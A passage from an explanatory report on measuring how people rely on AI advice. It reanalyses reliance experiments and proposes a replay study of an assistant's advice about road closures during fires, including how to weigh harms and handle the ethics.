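| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
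| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlighting raised relative AI reliance, with borderline statistical significance, but had no detectable effect on relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that highlighting reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more often. They also took the 71.9% as a sign that people without highlighting could recognise wrong advice.

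That second conclusion is doubtful. The people who kept their right answers 71.9% of the time switched to the AI's wrong answers the other 28.1% of the time. They switched to its right answers at nearly the same rate, 29.6%, so their high self-reliance seems to reflect a general reluctance to switch. With highlighting, people switched to right answers 38.9% of the time and to wrong answers 30.5% of the time, which suggests slightly better judgement.

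Schemmer and colleagues also chose reviews for the experiment so that half of the AI's advice was wrong, although the model was normally 86% accurate. This gave them enough errors to study, but it may have changed how people behaved. Rejecting most of the advice does little harm when half of it is wrong, but would do a lot of harm with a model that was right 86% of the time.

### Following too often, or on the wrong questions

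A person can follow an AI too often overall, or follow it the right amount but on the wrong questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees each question, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and must choose either the person's answer or the AI's.

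They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. In the 45 disagreements above, it is 24/45. The calculation then needs four scores, given here as numbers of right answers:

| Score | How to get it | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the AI, since it is right more often than the person | 30 |
| Benchmark | Choose as well as possible on every question | 45 |
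| Benchmark at the person's reliance level | Follow the AI exactly 24 times, on the best possible questions | 39 |
| Actual | What the person did | 27 |

The 39 consists of 24 questions where the AI was right and the 15 where the person was right. The other 6 are cases where the AI was right but the decision-maker had used up its 24 switches. The baseline and the benchmark differ by 15 answers, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. Guo and colleagues use this gap as the unit for both losses:

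reliance loss = (45 − 39) / 15 = 0.4

discrimination loss = (39 − 27) / 15 = 0.8

The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI 30 times, so a person who follows it 24 times under-relies by this definition. But the person loses twice as much by choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it as by following it too rarely. The losses add up to 1.2, and a total above 1 means the person would have done better by always following the AI.

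The benchmark of 45 is very demanding because it assumes that someone could identify every wrong answer. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases and asking what a sensible person could have learned from each group. Suppose the only useful clue was the age of the AI's source. The source was fresh in 25 of the 45 cases, and the AI was right in 23 of those. The source was stale in the other 20, and the AI was right in only 7. The best policy would be to follow the AI when its source was fresh and ignore it otherwise, which gives 23 + 13, or 36, right answers.

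That policy follows the AI 25 times, only once more than the person did. The reliance loss falls to 0.14 and the discrimination loss rises to 1.36, so nearly all the loss now comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. A timestamp might help this person choose when to follow the AI. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes wouldn't, though it might change how often they follow it.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly, and far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

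Another reanalysis showed that an experiment can be unable to test what it appears to test. In a study by Lai and Tan, an AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker gained very little from also seeing the human answers. So people had almost no chance of improving on the AI, however well they judged its advice.

### Obeying alarms and relying on silence

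People also rely on machines that haven't told them anything. A resident who has signed up for road alerts may assume that Canyon Road is open because none has arrived. Researchers who study alarms therefore measure two responses. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action as long as there is no alert. (This is a narrower meaning of "reliance" than the usual one.)

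In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on silence should depend on how often silence is right. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people treat the two separately. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no aid, some had a perfect alarm, and others had an alarm that made many errors of one kind, either false alarms or misses. Students knew which kind to expect.

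| | Perfect alarm | Alarm with many false alarms | Alarm with many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were right | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were right | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Students agreed with right alarms | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Students agreed with false alarms | – | 35% | – |
| Students agreed with right silences | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Students agreed with silence during a failure | – | – | 5% |

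The alarm that often sounded falsely never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. When it was silent, they agreed with it about as often as students with a perfect alarm did, but they followed the target much less accurately, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. False alarms had made them doubt the alarm both when it sounded and when it was silent, while misses seemed to affect only how far students relied on its silence.

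With about eight students per group, the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment still shows why studies should measure more than final answers, because the students' answers during silences barely changed while their performance on the other task suffered. A study of road advice should record how long people spend checking, and report results for "open", "closed" and no alert separately. An average over all three could hide the mistake of a resident who obeys every closure notice but treats silence as proof that a road is safe.

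### What researchers measure now

In a review, Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI through behaviour, most of them published from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 16 reported final accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance, 9 used relative self-reliance and 5 used accuracy after initial disagreement. Because the review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, the field as a whole probably uses the better measures less often than these 22 experiments did.

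Twenty of the 22 studies asked for an answer before giving advice. The measures depend on that first answer, but asking for it may change behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people can become attached to their first answer, and that in many real situations they don't decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice. For example, a resident who types "is Canyon Road open?" may have no first answer.

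Twenty studies also used lay people or paid online workers, often on tasks outside their experience, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis say that most studies measure isolated interactions and researchers have rarely explored how reliance develops over time, but they don't say how many studies did. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure reliance immediately after people see the advice. It mentions a few exceptions, including work by Kahr and colleagues on repeated legal decisions and a study that followed chess players' use of AI feedback.

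These measures are even harder to apply to chatbots. A conversation may have no single moment when the person accepts or rejects the advice, and one reply can contain a correct fact and a bad recommendation. A single agreement score can't show, for example, that someone believed a chatbot's report about a road but rejected its suggested route. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions, and judging reliance partly by what happens to those people, if necessary days or weeks later.

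### A proposed study of crisis advice

No experiment described so far follows people from receiving an uncertain answer in an emergency to the consequences. The experiment proposed below would, but nobody has run it.

Like the proposed test for calibrating assistants, the study would replay past emergencies, but with people taking part. It would need time-stamped web pages, social media posts and official logs from several dozen fires, floods and storms. Participants, ideally living in areas with similar dangers, would see the evidence available at a particular minute and decide what to do. An assistant limited to the same evidence would then reply. Its mistakes would be a real system's, so the researchers wouldn't have to invent them.

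| Stage | What happens | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Participants see a map and some early reports, then choose a route | Choice and confidence |
| Reply | The assistant answers, hedges or declines, depending on the participant's group | Time spent reading, and links opened |
| Action | Participants choose a route, wait, search or contact somebody | Every check, time used and final choice |
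| Feedback | Some learn the outcome soon, some days later and some not until the end | Trust and next choice |
| Correction | Half of those who received a wrong answer get a correction from the assistant | Belief, trust and any change of plan |
| Follow-up | Participants return after three days and two weeks for new events | Whether they still use the assistant, and whether they check it |

The assistant should treat all three groups alike when it has a fresh official report. When it has no such report, it should give one group its best guess, give another the same guess with the time and source of the evidence, and tell the third that it can't confirm the answer. An assistant that declined every question would be an unfair comparison, since no company would release one.

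A fourth group with no assistant would show what people do on their own. Researchers could also skip asking for a first choice from half the participants in every group. Comparing the two halves would show how much asking for that choice had changed the results.

Feedback needs to be realistic as well as delayed. Someone who takes the north road shouldn't automatically learn that Canyon Road was open. Randomly assigning who gets feedback would also show whether trust falls because people learn of an error or merely suspect one. The correction stage would include an uncorrected group, which Sen and Lee's experiment lacked.

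### After the assistant declines

The usual measures of reliance don't apply when the assistant declines, because there is no advice to follow or reject. A group that received fewer answers would have fewer chances to over-rely, and could look safer only because nobody counted the decisions its members made without an answer. Researchers should therefore compare coverage (the share of questions answered), selective risk (the error rate among those answers) and everyone's final choices, including on questions the assistant didn't answer.

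Studies should also record where people turn when the assistant declines to answer. Suppose 100 people get no answer about Canyon Road. Sixty ring a simulated county line, and 30 of them get through. The other 70 guess or ask a simulated neighbour. If the county is right 98% of the time and the guesses and neighbours are right 60% of the time, about 71 of the 100 choose the right road. An assistant that was 80% sure would have done better to answer, but if everyone had reached the county, declining would have been better. The simulated line should be busy about as often as the real one was, because if it is easier to reach, declining will look safer than it is.

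### Weighting errors by harm

Errors can be equally frequent but do very unequal amounts of harm. Suppose all 45 disagreements were about Canyon Road, and the illustrative harms are again 9 for driving towards a closed road and 2 for a needless detour. The table shows the total harm if the AI had always said "open" and if it had always said "closed", with the person's mistakes unchanged.

| | AI said "open" | AI said "closed" |
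|---|---|---|
| Harm from 6 cases of over-reliance | 54 | 12 |
| Harm from 12 cases of under-reliance | 24 | 108 |
| Total harm | 78 | 120 |
| Total if the person had always followed the AI | 135 | 30 |
| Total if the person had always ignored it | 60 | 270 |

The over-reliance and under-reliance rates are 40% in both columns, and the AI is right in two-thirds of the cases in each. But when the AI says "open", over-reliance causes most of the harm, so the person would be safer ignoring it. When it says "closed", under-reliance causes most of the harm, so the person would be safer following it.

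People will disagree about how many needless detours are as bad as one person driving into a fire, so the researchers should publish the weights they give each error before collecting data and show whether other reasonable weights would change the conclusion. They should also report the unweighted counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Ethical and practical limits

Replaying old events avoids the most serious ethical problem, giving some people in a real fire worse answers than others. Delayed feedback would still leave some participants with false beliefs for days, so researchers should change the names of roads and towns to prevent anyone from acting on those beliefs. Realistic reports could also distress people who have lived through a fire. Participants should know what the study involves before they agree to take part, and be able to leave without losing their payment.

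Jones and colleagues told participants in advance that their study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. A crisis study could be more open by warning participants that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes. The warning would probably make people more careful than usual, so the study might underestimate how much they over-rely on assistants in daily life. Comparisons between groups would be less affected, because all groups would get the same warning. Participants who drop out should still receive corrections to the assistant's mistakes.

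Changing the names would also make it harder for the assistant to recognise a fire from its training text, though it might still recognise a distinctive one. The archives will have gaps because people delete posts, counties overwrite road pages, and nobody records what neighbours tell each other. A replay built from what survives may contain more official information than residents had at the time.

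If 20% of one group made a dangerous final choice and 15% of another did, researchers would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would require about 3,600 people, while the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had about 309 participants on average. The study would need even more people to allow for dropouts and because people who see the same event tend to make the same mistakes.

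Over-reliance is especially hard to measure in one person. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, it will give someone who sees ten events about two wrong answers, and that person's own first answer may have been right for only one of those two events. Researchers would have to pool many people's results instead of labelling individuals as too trusting. Adding wrong answers, as Schemmer and colleagues did, would make over-reliance easier to measure but the assistant less realistic.

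Losing participants between sessions could also distort the results, because people who no longer trust the assistant may not come back. Researchers could reduce this dropout by paying participants the same amount for returning whether or not they use the assistant. That would help researchers distinguish people who have stopped using the assistant from people who have left the study.

Participants in the replay sit at a desk, where they can't smell smoke and know that a wrong turn won't hurt them. Records of real conversations during a fire would be more realistic, but they rarely show what someone believed beforehand or which road they took. Interviews after a fire could fill in some of these gaps, although memories change. Researchers could compare the replay with such records where the two overlap, for instance by checking whether people call the county as often in the study as they did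 in the fire.
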